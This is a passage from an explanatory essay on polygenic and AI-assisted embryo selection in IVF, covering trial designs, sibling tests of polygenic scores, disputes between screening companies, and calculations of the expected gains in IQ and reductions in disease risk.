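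Researchers could have both the software and embryologists choose from every woman's embryos, then randomise only the women for whom they choose different embryos. To detect a five-point difference in live births among these women, researchers would need about 2,000 in each group, which would mean screening about 12,000. An ordinary trial would have to randomise about 35,000 women to detect the same effect. Clinics that use the software already score every batch, so the screening would add little work. To detect a ten-point difference, researchers would need about 500 women in each group, slightly fewer than in the iDAScore trial.

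The study's main outcome should be a live birth after the first transfer. The researchers should then follow each couple through their remaining embryos, recording the number of months, transfers and miscarriages before a birth and how many couples gave up. They should also publish the babies' sex, and someone other than the manufacturer should fund the study.

A trial that began in April 2026 has some of these features. *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026) describes a plan to randomise 520 participants. The copy of the registry entry on Syfrah lists live birth after the first transfer as the main outcome and cumulative births over a year as another. But the software combines the embryo's appearance with a test of DNA shed into its dish, so if it does better than an embryologist, it will be unclear how much of the improvement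 came from the DNA test.

New versions of the software will appear before any large trial ends, which Illingworth and colleagues see as a reason to look for other methods. The design proposed here would partly solve this problem. If the researchers kept the films, they could run a later version on them and see which of each woman's two candidate embryos it ranked higher. Because the trial would have assigned each woman one of the two at random, they could compare the women who received the higher-ranked embryo with those who received the other, without recruiting anyone new.

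## Whether polygenic scores can tell siblings apart

Researchers can test an image-based ranking by counting pregnancies. To test a polygenic score for a disease of middle or old age, they have to use adults whose health they already know. The choice of adults matters because a couple's embryos are siblings, and a score that distinguishes well between strangers may do worse between siblings.

### What a score absorbs from families

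*Reading tea leaves?* (Coop, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical study that searches the DNA of Parisians for variants linked to drinking strong tea. English immigrants drink more of it than other Parisians, so any variant that is slightly more common among the English will look like a tea variant, even if it has no effect on tea drinking. A score adds up thousands of variants, so a tiny bias at each one can become a large bias in the total. A similar bias affected studies of height. From 2012 onwards, several reported that northern Europeans had clearly higher genetic scores for height than southern Europeans. The pattern did not reappear when other researchers used data from UK Biobank, a British project with DNA and health records from about half a million volunteers. They found that differences in ancestry had distorted the original results.

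The parents' home can also distort a score. Parents who carry variants associated with longer schooling tend to have more education and money, which benefit their children. Those variants then predict the children's schooling partly through the home, and would do so even if the children had not inherited them. Mate choice adds another distortion. Coop points out that if tea drinkers tended to have children with tall people, the children would inherit variants for both traits, and variants for height would begin to predict tea drinking.

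Full siblings have the same ancestors and the same parents, and usually the same home, so chance alone decides how their genes differ. A simple model shows why comparing them helps:

$$Y_{ij} = \delta X_{ij} + F_i + e_{ij}$$

*Y* is the trait of sibling *j* in family *i*, *X* is that sibling's score, *F* is everything the family's children share, and *e* is everything else. Among strangers, *F* tends to be higher where *X* is higher, so the score gets credit for both. Subtracting one sibling from the other removes *F*:

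$$Y_{i1} - Y_{i2} = \delta\,(X_{i1} - X_{i2}) + (e_{i1} - e_{i2})$$

The remaining slope, *δ*, is the within-family effect. Researchers usually divide it by *β*, the slope among strangers. Suppose each extra unit of score adds two months of schooling through biology and is associated with another two months due to the home. Strangers one unit apart will differ by four months on average and siblings by two, so the ratio *δ*/*β* is 0.5.

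Even a score with a ratio of 1 separates embryos less than strangers, because siblings' scores are closer together. The variance among siblings is about half that of the population, so the typical gap between their scores is about 71 per cent as wide. This explains the factor of 1.4 in Herasight's complaint about Genomic Prediction's calculator. A company can calculate the correction for the narrower spread, but it needs data on siblings to estimate the ratio.

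### The sibling tests

Subtracting one sibling's results from the other's works poorly for diseases, because in most pairs neither sibling is ill and the comparison reveals little. Orchid and Herasight therefore use a method from Alexander Young, a geneticist who now works for Herasight. It reconstructs the parents' scores from their children's DNA and tests whether children who scored above their parents' average were more likely to fall ill. A child's difference from that average depends only on which of the parents' genetic variants the child happened to inherit. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* shows the same random variation in Genomic Prediction's IVF families, where the embryos' scores scatter around their parents' average and some are higher or lower than both parents' scores.

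In *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* (2020), an early sibling test, Genomic Prediction reported lower risk for every disease it tested. Orchid's *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families* followed. Herasight presented its disease scores in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* and tested its intelligence score separately. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) tested nine scores for Nucleus in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*. Two studies came from outside the companies. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, from King's College London, covers intelligence and education. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested breast cancer scores on Chinese sisters in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*.

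| Test | Scores and people | Result among siblings | Funding or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Diabetes, cancers, heart disease; 11,883 pairs | Lower risk for all diseases tested | Sells the test |
| Orchid | Six diseases and depression; 46,194 people in 24,879 families | 92 to 104% of the effect among strangers | Sells the test |
| Herasight, disease | 17 diseases | No detectable loss for 16; some loss for osteoporosis | Sells the test |
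| Herasight, intelligence | 4,642 British and 736 American pairs | 88% and 96% of the effect among strangers | Herasight paid; all authors are employees with shares |
| Cordogan and colleagues | Nine diseases; 40,872 siblings in 18,840 families | Comparable for eight | Nucleus's chief executive is a co-author |
| King's College London | Intelligence and education | About half the predictive power lost | Senior author advises Nucleus |
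| Wang and colleagues | Breast cancer; 184 women | Modest discrimination | Hospital group and provincial funds |

For disease, these results are better than critics might have expected. They also make sense, since parents' income probably affects a child's schooling more than their risk of prostate cancer. But "no loss" here means that the researchers detected none. Orchid estimates the within-family effect for depression at 0.26, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.41, compared with 0.28 among strangers, so a loss of more than half is possible. Orchid's rows for atrial fibrillation and depression also have the same estimates and intervals, although atrial fibrillation had over three times as many cases, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

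Orchid left out schizophrenia and bipolar disorder because UK Biobank has too few affected siblings. It also left out type 1 diabetes, coeliac disease and Alzheimer's because its model doesn't suit diseases whose genetic risk is dominated by a few strong variants. The omissions are understandable, but a couple with a family history of schizophrenia can't use a result on heart disease to judge the schizophrenia score.

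A ratio near 1 also doesn't show how strong a score is, because a weak score can keep all of its small effect within families. Geneticists measure strength by liability R², the share of variation in people's underlying predisposition to a disease that the score accounts for. For type 2 diabetes, Cordogan and colleagues report 22.9 per cent and Herasight's scores reach 21 per cent. Herasight calculates that the figure for Orchid's diabetes score is only about 5 per cent, yet Orchid found no loss of effect for diabetes among siblings.

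Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence of how a published score performs when tested by people who don't sell it. They recruited 74 women with breast cancer and 110 sisters without it, who were older than their sisters had been at diagnosis. None carried a known high-risk mutation. The best of three scores, built for East Asian women from 263 variants, had an AUC of 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.52 to 0.68), so a woman with cancer had a higher score than a woman without it about 60 per cent of the time. Similar scores usually reach about 0.63 or 0.64 among unrelated women. The drop looks small, but with so few women it could be larger or absent. Wang and colleagues also describe an ordinary regression across all the women, not a comparison of each patient with her own sister, so some differences between families may remain in the result.

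No outside team appears to have repeated a company's sibling test with that company's own scores. The agreement between the companies' results is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they partly tested different scores on the same families. Orchid in its analysis, Herasight in the larger of its two intelligence tests and Nucleus for its latest models all used siblings from UK Biobank.

### Two answers on intelligence

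Herasight and the King's College London team found noticeably different losses in predictive power when scores were used to compare siblings rather than strangers. In UK Biobank, Herasight found that a rise of one standard deviation in its score went with a rise of 0.41 standard deviations in test results among strangers and 0.36 among siblings. That is a loss of about 12 per cent, though the data are consistent with anything from about 3 to 22 per cent. According to a summary of the King's study, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, about half of the predictive power came from differences between families, with less loss for height and body mass index.

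Part of the gap may come from the units. If the King's figure refers to the variation explained, which depends on the square of the effect, losing half of it means the effect falls by about 30 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent for Herasight. The scores also differ. Herasight left out data on years of schooling because scores built from schooling lose much of their power within families. So both results could be right, and a couple should ask how a company built its IQ score before relying on either result.

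Herasight also corrects for the unreliability of the UK Biobank test, an adjustment parents may not notice. The test has thirteen questions and takes a few minutes, so luck and tiredness affect the result. Its reliability is 0.607, and dividing the within-family effect by the square root of that number raises the effect from 0.36 to 0.46. The reasoning is sound because parents care about their child's ability, not the result of one short test. But the correction assumes that the polygenic score predicts general ability rather than skill at these particular questions. Herasight obtained about 0.44 from statistical models that combined several tests, which makes the assumption more credible.

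Nucleus says that its September 2026 model explains about 19 per cent of the cognitive variation among family members, Radar Digital reports. If that holds for the differences between two siblings, the correlation *r* is the square root of 0.19, or about 0.44. On the usual assumption that both quantities follow a bell curve, the chance that the sibling with the higher score is also the more intelligent is

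$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

The score is clearly informative, but it would pick the wrong sibling in more than a third of pairs, compared with half for a coin toss. The top scorer among ten embryos would usually not be the most intelligent of the ten.

### The companies' quarrel

Much of what the public knows about weak scores comes from rival sellers. In July 2025, Herasight criticised three competitors in the same week that it launched its own service.

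It criticised Orchid for measuring the accuracy of its Alzheimer's score with a model that also included each person's age. Age predicts Alzheimer's very well among adults, but it does little to distinguish a couple's embryos, which would all be born within a few years of one another. After the criticism, Orchid published a figure without age, an AUC of 0.724. Herasight replied that Orchid still hadn't published the matching figure, 0.745, for the academic score it had compared its own with. Orchid defended its method as a like-for-like comparison with the earlier paper. That was a fair answer about the original figure, but parents need the one without age.

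Herasight criticised Genomic Prediction's tests by citing that company's own 2022 paper. In the paper, choosing between siblings by Genomic Prediction's health index did not reduce risk by a statistically significant amount for 11 of 20 diseases, including breast cancer and schizophrenia. Herasight concluded that the data suggest the tests don't work, which goes too far because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Herasight's claim that its own scores lose nothing within families likewise rests on failing to detect a loss. Scott Alexander looked at the same results for Astral Codex Ten and guessed, with wide error bars, that most of Genomic Prediction's scores lose about a quarter of their benefit among siblings.

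Nucleus drew the harshest criticism. Herasight calculated the accuracy implied by five adult customers' reports. For attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the reports implied that Nucleus's 12 variants explained 4 per cent or more of the variation in risk. The best published scores use millions of variants and explain about 1 per cent. When Herasight rebuilt the 12-variant score and tested it in UK Biobank, it did no better than chance. The sample was small and came only from adults, but the ADHD result doesn't depend on the reports being typical.

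At the time, Nucleus's website argued that disease scores were largely free of family effects, which suggested that the company saw little need for sibling tests. The October 2025 paper by Cordogan and colleagues departed from that position. In *Genomics Goes Public*, Nucleus also announced the release of nine disease models whose weights anyone can download. This is the most useful thing any of the companies has done in the dispute, because outsiders can now check those models without the company's help. Herasight keeps the weights of its intelligence score secret as a commercial asset, though it repeated its analysis with a score built from published data.

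*Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) describes a November 2025 exchange between Nucleus and a blogger called Sichuan Mala, along with litigation in the industry, and takes no side on the allegations. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. Radar Digital reports that the watchdog saw no proof that the company could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. A model that ranks two siblings correctly about 64 per cent of the time could pass a sibling test and still not be accurate enough to support that advertising claim.

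Few experts are entirely independent of the dispute. Alexander notes that every side used to cite Young as an authority on how scores mislead, and he takes Young's move to Herasight as a sign that its products are probably sound. But the move also meant that the field lost one of its best-known independent judges. Turkheimer points out in *The New Eugenics Companies* that Robert Plomin, senior author on the King's study, is a consultant to Nucleus. The study's findings don't favour polygenic scores for IQ, so this tie gives no obvious reason to doubt them.

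### Families outside Europe

Most variants in a score are only markers. They lie near the variant that affects the trait, and the two usually occur together because people in a population share much of their history. Coop explains that in a population with a different history, the marker and the causal variant may often occur separately, and other variants that affect the trait there may have been too rare in Europe for anyone to find.

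Herasight tested its intelligence score on American children. Compared with children of European descent, the effect was 89 per cent as large in Hispanic children, 66 per cent in African American children and 59 per cent in East Asian children, though the last figure comes from only 136 children. The African American figure means the score explains less than half as much variation in those children as in children of European descent. Diabetes scores show a similar gap. Alexander reports that a European couple choosing among five embryos could expect to cut relative risk by 47 per cent, and an African couple by 29 per cent.

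Companies can narrow the gap between ancestries by favouring variants that probably have a biological function. Herasight says this improved its disease scores most for people of African and East Asian descent. But its intelligence results by ancestry come from comparing unrelated people, not siblings, and the study by Wang and colleagues is a rare sibling test outside European populations.

Ancestry can also make a report misleading even when the ranking is right. Herasight found that Nucleus's adult reports gave everyone the same baseline risk for a disease, even though the disease may be much more common in some populations than in others. Embryos from one couple would share that error, so their order would hardly change, but the parents would be misled about the size of the risks.

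### Another generation, another environment

UK Biobank's volunteers were born between the 1930s and about 1970, whereas an embryo transferred today will reach sixty in the late 2080s. As an extreme comparison, Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that a score for educational achievement derived from sixteenth-century women would predict nothing about people today. Hardly any of those women could attend school, so whatever helped the few who did would have little to do with learning.

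A sibling comparison can show that a score had an effect in the siblings' circumstances, but not whether the effect will last, because both siblings grew up in the same era. Changes in medical treatment can alter the effect, as can changes in upbringing. If a new drug halved everyone's risk of diabetes, the embryos' ranking would stay the same, but the differences in risk between them would halve. A drug that suppressed appetite might most help people whose variants make them hungry, which could change the ranking.

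For intelligence, there is some evidence that scores keep working in later generations. Herasight trained its score mainly on British adults, but the American children in its second test were born in the 2000s, and the within-family effect was about the same in both groups (0.36). The interval for the children runs from about 0.26 to 0.47, so the test could have missed a moderate change. Herasight also found that the score worked about equally well whatever the parents' education, income or level of conflict. But that comparison covers homes in one country at one time, so it can't show how well the score would work after sixty years of change.

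### Side effects and misread DNA

Selecting for one trait can shift others through pleiotropy. Alexander gives the example of variants associated with higher intelligence and with anorexia. He argues that parents whose daughter got into Harvard wouldn't be dismayed to learn that her risk of anorexia was slightly higher, so he sees no reason to object when selection produces the same combination. The argument works where people know both associations and the benefit is clearly larger. He also claims that only deliberately perverse selection can make a child worse off in expectation. That is doubtful. A lower genetic risk of obesity is linked to a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia, so parents who simply want a slim child could do so too.

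Herasight looked for side effects of its intelligence score on 20 psychological traits in the American children. Those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and psychosis, and no more autistic traits. But this analysis compared unrelated children, so privileged homes may explain part of the pattern, and at nine or ten the children were too young for most cases of anorexia or schizophrenia to have appeared. The company also checked 19 diseases among British siblings. Most of the effects pointed towards better health, though only the one for high blood pressure was statistically significant. These results make a large hidden harm unlikely for the conditions tested, but provide no evidence about others.

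Errors in reading the DNA seem to be a smaller problem. In one comparison of embryos' scores with the same children's scores after birth, the squared correlation was 0.947, which suggests that error accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance. Among one couple's embryos the share would be nearer 10 per cent, because siblings' true scores differ less while the error stays the same size. That would weaken the score's correlation with the trait by only about a twentieth. The error could still reverse the ranking of two embryos with almost equal scores, but choosing one over the other would make little difference.

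### What siblings can't show

Supporters sometimes describe a sibling comparison as a natural randomised trial. This is partly apt, because chance decides which sibling inherits the higher score. If that sibling is healthier on average, the inherited difference must be part of the cause. Good sibling studies therefore answer the objection that scores merely reflect family privilege, and that objection now looks weak for several common diseases.

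Siblings inherit a random mix of their parents' genes, but the siblings in these studies were conceived naturally in the last century, and the data include only those who survived and volunteered. Volunteering can distort the result. Herasight argues that it makes the company's estimate for intelligence too low, because a low-scoring sibling who joins a study has probably done better than the score would suggest. The parents were also never told their children's scores. Researchers can test whether a prediction made from a biopsy holds up after IVF, in a new generation, with parents who know the result, only by studying children who were scored as embryos.

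The study that should most interest sceptics could start now, with an independent team testing the sellers' current scores on siblings outside UK Biobank whose data no company had used in training. The team would fix its analysis in advance and include enough African and Asian families to give a clear answer. Nucleus's nine models are already available, and the other companies could share their weights confidentially. Critics could no longer fairly call the scores unproven among siblings if most of the effect remained, but the companies would have to cut their advertised benefits if half of it disappeared.

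Supporters would learn more from comparing siblings across birth years. Researchers could measure the within-family effect of scores built from people born before 1970 in siblings born in each later decade, starting with traits that appear early, such as type 1 diabetes, asthma and school results. If the effect declined steadily, any prediction about the 2080s would be less credible, however well the score worked in UK Biobank.

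Height offers the earliest check on predictions made for embryos, because Herasight and Nucleus already predict it and it is easy to measure in children. Researchers could test whether children who scored above their parents' average as embryos grow taller than their parents' scores would suggest. Height scores are strong enough that about a hundred children should give an answer, probably by the mid-2030s. If even the height score failed, parents would have little reason to trust the others. Success would answer part of the complaint by Wang and colleagues that the predictions are still unvalidated at the embryo level, though it would not prove that the Alzheimer's score works.

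## How much choosing among a few embryos can change

Even a score that works well between siblings can only help a couple choose from the embryos they have. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) published the first estimate of the gain from this choice that used data from real people rather than mathematical models alone. They calculated that a child from the top-scoring of five embryos would have an IQ about 2.5 points higher, or be about 2.5 centimetres taller, than a child from the couple's average embryo. Scores have improved since then, and the same method now gives a larger gain for IQ, but much of the increase disappears when the calculation allows for failed transfers.

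### The formula for the gain

Suppose a couple transfer the embryo with the highest score instead of picking one at random. The expected gain in the trait is

$$G = \frac{b\,\sigma\,E_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here *b* is the within-family effect, or how many standard deviations the trait rises when the score rises by one standard deviation. The trait's standard deviation is *σ*, which is 15 points for IQ. *E*<sub>n</sub> is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

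The √2 is there because siblings' scores differ less than strangers' scores. A couple's embryos scatter around the average of the parents' two scores. If the score has a variance of 1 in the whole population, that average has a variance of 1/2 when the parents are unrelated. The next generation as a whole still has a variance of 1, so the other half must come from differences between siblings. The standard deviation among siblings' scores is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71.

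Herasight measured an effect of 0.36 for its intelligence score among adult siblings, and no outside team has repeated the result. At that effect size, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would give an expected gain of about 4.4 IQ points (0.36 × 15 × 1.16 ÷ 1.41).

| Embryos | Average highest draw | Gain in IQ points if the first transfer works | Gain if each transfer has a 50% chance of a birth |
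|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.9 | 4.3 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. A thousand would give a gain of about 12 points, only twice the gain from ten. A better score helps more, because the gain rises in proportion to *b*. The polygenic score for IQ that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3 per cent of the variation, while an effect of 0.36 corresponds to about 13 per cent. That difference accounts for the whole rise from 2.5 points to 4.4. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language guide from the same group, correctly predicted that larger studies would soon raise the figure for IQ.

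Karavani and colleagues also tested their version of the formula by scoring embryos simulated from real people's DNA. They used 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples for height and 919 young Greek men for cognitive ability. The average gains were close to the predictions, but individual couples' gains varied. With ten embryos, the predicted gain ranged from about one IQ point to seven.

### Working down the list

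The 4.4 points assume that the first transfer produces a baby. If each transfer has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, half of couples will have the top-ranked embryo, a quarter the second, an eighth the third, and so on. Five draws from a bell curve, arranged from highest to lowest, average 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16. Weighting each by its chance of becoming the child gives

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1.16)+\tfrac{1}{4}(0.50)+\tfrac{1}{8}(0)-\tfrac{1}{16}(0.50)-\tfrac{1}{32}(1.16)}{31/32}\approx 0.66$$

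The division by 31/32 leaves out the one couple in 32 for whom every transfer fails. Putting 0.66 into the formula in place of 1.16 reduces the gain to about 2.5 points, so failed transfers cancel nearly all the improvement in the score since 2019. (The 2019 estimate ignored them too, and would fall to about 1.4.)

Earlier estimates for disease also failed to allow for embryos that never become babies. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, describe a free online calculator and the first published model to allow for them. They also show that a common shortcut, replacing the number of embryos with the average number of births, still exaggerates the benefit. This is because ranking does nothing for couples with only one embryo capable of becoming a child, and couples with four or five such embryos don't gain enough extra to offset that.

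Several other assumptions favour the seller. The calculation assumes that the parents' genetic scores are uncorrelated, but people tend to marry others like themselves, which makes their embryos more alike. It also ranks the embryos on IQ alone. If a couple gave equal weight to IQ and three unrelated traits, the gain in IQ would halve. Finally, the calculation covers only one child. A couple who want two must use a lower-ranked embryo for the second, and the second-ranked of five is expected to be only 1.9 IQ points above the average embryo.

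### One child is not an average

Any one child may differ greatly from the average prediction. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with adult children, treating the siblings as if they had been embryos. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family's average.

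IQ is harder to predict than height. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ choosing among ten embryos with a score that explained 15 per cent of the variation in IQ, slightly better than Herasight's. They assumed, very generously, that the score and the parents' IQs together captured everything inherited about intelligence. The child's expected IQ was 106, but there was about a one in four chance that it would be below 100.

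This means most parents could never tell whether the ranking had worked. The average gain can still have value, since people buy insurance and change their diets for benefits they may never notice.

### What the companies claim

Astral Codex Ten reported in 2025 that selecting embryos by Herasight's IQ score would add six to nine points, and gave six as the estimate for five embryos. Herasight corrects for an unreliable intelligence test, which raises the effect from 0.36 to 0.46 and the formula's result to 5.7 points. If that correction is sound, the company's estimate is about right for a couple whose first transfer works. A gain of nine points would require about twenty embryos. With a 50 per cent birth rate, five embryos give 3.2 points even after the correction. Scott Alexander describes six points as a quarter of the gap between an average person and an average Ivy League student, so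 3.2 points would be about an eighth.

Nucleus's projection of a 14.3-point difference compares the best of ten embryos with the worst. The formula gives almost the same number if, as Nucleus says, its score explains 19 per cent of the variation among siblings. But parents who skipped the test wouldn't deliberately transfer the worst embryo, so a random choice is a better comparison. Measured that way, the gain is half as large, about 7 points, and it falls to about 5 when half of transfers fail. Unless a company has adjusted its predictions for noise in the scores, the top embryo will also look better on the report than it is.

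### Why a small shift can halve a rare disease

People either develop schizophrenia or they don't, so the gain formula can't be applied to it directly. Geneticists use the liability-threshold model, which assumes that everyone has an underlying liability to the disease, and that those whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill:

$$L = s + e, \qquad \text{ill if } L > t$$

The score's contribution is *s*, and *e* is everything else: genes the score misses, upbringing and luck. Liability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The share of people above the threshold *t* equals the share who get the disease, so for a disease that affects 1 per cent of people, *t* is 2.33.

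Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, applied this model to embryos. A schizophrenia score that explains 8 per cent of the variation in liability has a correlation with liability of √0.08, or about 0.28. Choosing the lowest-risk of five embryos lowers expected liability by 0.28 × 1.16 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.23 standard deviations. This small shift roughly halves the risk, because only about half as many people lie beyond 2.56 standard deviations on a bell curve as beyond 2.33. Lencz and colleagues put the reduction at 52 per cent. When they simulated embryos from the genomes of about 900 people with schizophrenia and 1,600 without, it was still around 45 per cent.

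The effect is large because, in this model, most people who are ill are only just over the threshold. Lencz and colleagues illustrate this with IQ. If everyone below 70 counts as impaired, a gain of 2.5 points moves a third of them above 70, although going from 69 to 71.5 would hardly change someone's life. They accept that diagnostic thresholds can also be somewhat arbitrary. A diagnosis of schizophrenia marks a much clearer boundary than an IQ of 70, but for high blood pressure or obesity, a large fall in diagnoses may mean only a small improvement in health.

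The reduction in risk also depends on how a couple use the scores. They could exclude any embryo in the top 2 per cent for risk and choose at random among the rest, as a clinic does with single-gene tests. With five embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variation, this would lower risk by less than 10 per cent, because fewer than one batch in ten contains such an embryo and most people who fall ill don't have extreme scores. Choosing the lowest-risk embryo uses the differences in risk within every batch, and can roughly halve the risk of a disease that affects up to 5 per cent of people. ESHRE is right that discarding high scorers achieves little, but this objection doesn't apply to couples who transfer the lowest-risk embryo first.

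### Relative and absolute risk

The relative risk reduction is the fall in risk as a share of the starting risk, and the absolute risk reduction is the same fall in percentage points. Companies have an obvious reason to advertise the relative figure, which is larger. ASRM gives the example of type 1 diabetes, where selection lowers the risk for couples of European ancestry by 35 per cent. Only 0.34 per cent of Americans have the disease, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, or one case avoided for about every 830 children. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it comes from an analysis by Turley and others that, according to Capalbo and colleagues, assumed ten embryos to choose from.

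Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to test five embryos. At that price, avoiding one case of type 1 diabetes this way would cost about $2.7 million. The test covers a dozen diseases, so not all of that cost should be attributed to type 1 diabetes, but the test isn't worth buying for that disease alone if a couple has no family history of it.

Families with a history of a disease have much more to gain. Klausner and colleagues work through several cases:

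| Couple and method | Risk without selection | Risk with selection | Relative fall | Couples screened per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, no history (ASRM) | 0.34% | 0.22% | 35% | About 830 |
| Schizophrenia, no history, lowest of five (Lencz and colleagues) | 1% | 0.5% | 52% | About 200 |
| Heart disease, no history, excluding the top tenth when two embryos would lead to births (Klausner and colleagues) | 8.3% | 7.91% | 5% | About 260 |
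| Schizophrenia, one parent affected, about four embryos (Klausner and colleagues) | 7.95% | 6.43% | 19% | About 66 |
| Type 1 diabetes, one child already affected, five embryos (Klausner and colleagues) | 4.45% | 2.24% | 50% | About 45 |

Only the last two rows allow for failed transfers. The schizophrenia rows show why a relative figure can mislead in either direction, since the couple with an affected parent get a much smaller percentage reduction in risk but three times the absolute benefit. In the last row, both parents also had unusually high scores for type 1 diabetes. At Genomic Prediction's price, couples like them would together pay about $150,000 for each case avoided.

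Genomic Prediction's own figures for type 1 diabetes are higher. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* cites a 45 to 72 per cent reduction in relative risk from an earlier study of adult siblings. Capalbo and colleagues explain that the study used high-risk families, and that the reduction was 45 per cent when choosing between two siblings and 72 per cent when choosing among five. All the siblings had been born, so the comparison doesn't account for failed embryo transfers.

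Failed transfers also cut the benefit for common diseases. Herasight reports a 47 per cent reduction in the risk of type 2 diabetes for a European couple with five embryos. The liability model gives almost the same figure if the score explains 21 per cent of the variation, the disease affects one person in five and the first transfer works. If half of transfers fail, the reduction falls to about 29 per cent. That would still lower the child's risk from about 20 per cent to 14 per cent, the largest absolute benefit in these examples for a couple with no family history.

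Couples rarely want to avoid only one disease. Capalbo and colleagues report that when Genomic Prediction chose one sibling from each pair of adult siblings using an index of 11 diseases, the median reduction in disease risk was 20 per cent. In a later study with 20 diseases, it was about 8 per cent. Total health should still improve as the list grows, but each disease on it matters less to the ranking. Selecting against one disease can also raise the risk of another that is negatively correlated with it. Lencz and colleagues estimate that this increase is typically about 6 per cent, and as much as 22 per cent for the most negatively correlated pairs. These are relative figures too, so the absolute harm would usually be small.

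### Scores from real embryos

Wang and colleagues examined 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles in which Chinese couples were already testing for a single-gene disease. These couples had better prospects than most IVF patients, yet only 55 per cent of cycles produced three or more embryos suitable for transfer. Within a typical cycle, the highest and lowest breast cancer scores were about 25 percentile points apart.

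The team then compared choosing the embryo with the lowest score to choosing the one that looked best. Choosing by score lowered the average score by 12 percentile points, or 10 when the couple also excluded embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes. If the score predicts breast cancer only as weakly as it did among the sisters in the same study, a 12-point shift would reduce a daughter's risk of the disease by very roughly a seventh. Wang and colleagues don't convert the shift into risk themselves, and they warn that it doesn't demonstrate a clinical benefit.

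Parents' own genes limit the choice further. Among couples whose scores were in the top fifth, 71 per cent of the embryos also had high scores. Such couples can select their lowest-risk embryo, but its risk will often not be low.

### The Melbourne assessment

Polyakov and colleagues, mostly based at the University of Melbourne, judged polygenic embryo screening as they would any screening test and came out against it. They accepted that laboratories could probably read the DNA well enough, but thought the scores were unlikely to predict disease accurately in future environments and called their usefulness "highly questionable".

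The Melbourne group cite Karavani and colleagues and Lencz and colleagues as showing that selection has extremely limited benefits. That is fair for height and IQ with the scores available in 2019. For schizophrenia and Crohn's disease, the benefits are limited only in absolute terms, since Lencz and colleagues found that selection could roughly halve the risk of each. The Melbourne group also argue that embryos from one couple are too alike for selection to achieve much, but this similarity reduces the gain by less than a third, and the √2 in the formula already accounts for it.

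Their most original argument is that a couple could lower most of the risks on a typical report by choosing a girl, probably by more than if they used the scores, because schizophrenia, heart disease, stroke and type 2 diabetes are all more common in men. A ranking by total predicted risk might therefore implicitly favour girls. Companies can avoid this by comparing each embryo only with others of its sex. The argument is still a useful check on the size of the benefit, because few people think being born male is a medical problem that justifies IVF.

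In February 2026, the group's lead author, Polyakov, still described the likely benefits as "vanishingly small", perhaps a few IQ points and one to three centimetres of height (Polyakov 2026, *Want a tall, smart child*). Those numbers agree well with the formula, even for current scores. Whether they count as vanishingly small depends on what a couple must do to get them.

### Couples who are having IVF anyway

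For a couple who already need IVF and a biopsy, the main extra cost is the test, which has ranged from $3,250 for five embryos at Genomic Prediction to $50,000 for Herasight's full service. Alexander is probably right that the test is worth buying at the lowest price for a couple with a family history of a serious disease, even after greatly reducing the expected benefit to account for failed transfers.

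The case is weaker at the highest price. Herasight says its longevity index typically adds one to four years of healthy life. Alexander tried it on twenty embryos, and the best gained 1.66 years. At $50,000, that is about $30,000 per healthy year, which would be a reasonable price for a drug that worked now. But these years would come late in the child's life, and few couples have twenty embryos.

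Choosing an embryo by its scores may also carry medical risks. The embryo with the best scores may not be the one an embryologist would have transferred first, and Capalbo and colleagues warn that this could lower the chance of pregnancy. The only evidence they found was a conference abstract, which reported no effect. A couple who eventually transfer every embryo would risk only an extra failed transfer. Couples who would otherwise have skipped the biopsy also take on its risks. Recent studies suggest that biopsy doesn't reduce live births, although it may make premature birth and high blood pressure in pregnancy more common.

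Couples who already need IVF take on the least extra burden from the test, but they also tend to gain the least because they often produce few embryos. For a 42-year-old woman with two embryos, the ranking would add less than one point to her child's expected IQ if each transfer had a 50 per cent chance of success, and her real chance is probably lower. If a couple with five embryos went through a second IVF cycle to get ten, that cycle would add about 1.8 points. Alexander puts the price of a cycle at $15,000, and the woman would have to repeat the injections and the surgery.

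### Couples who could conceive without it

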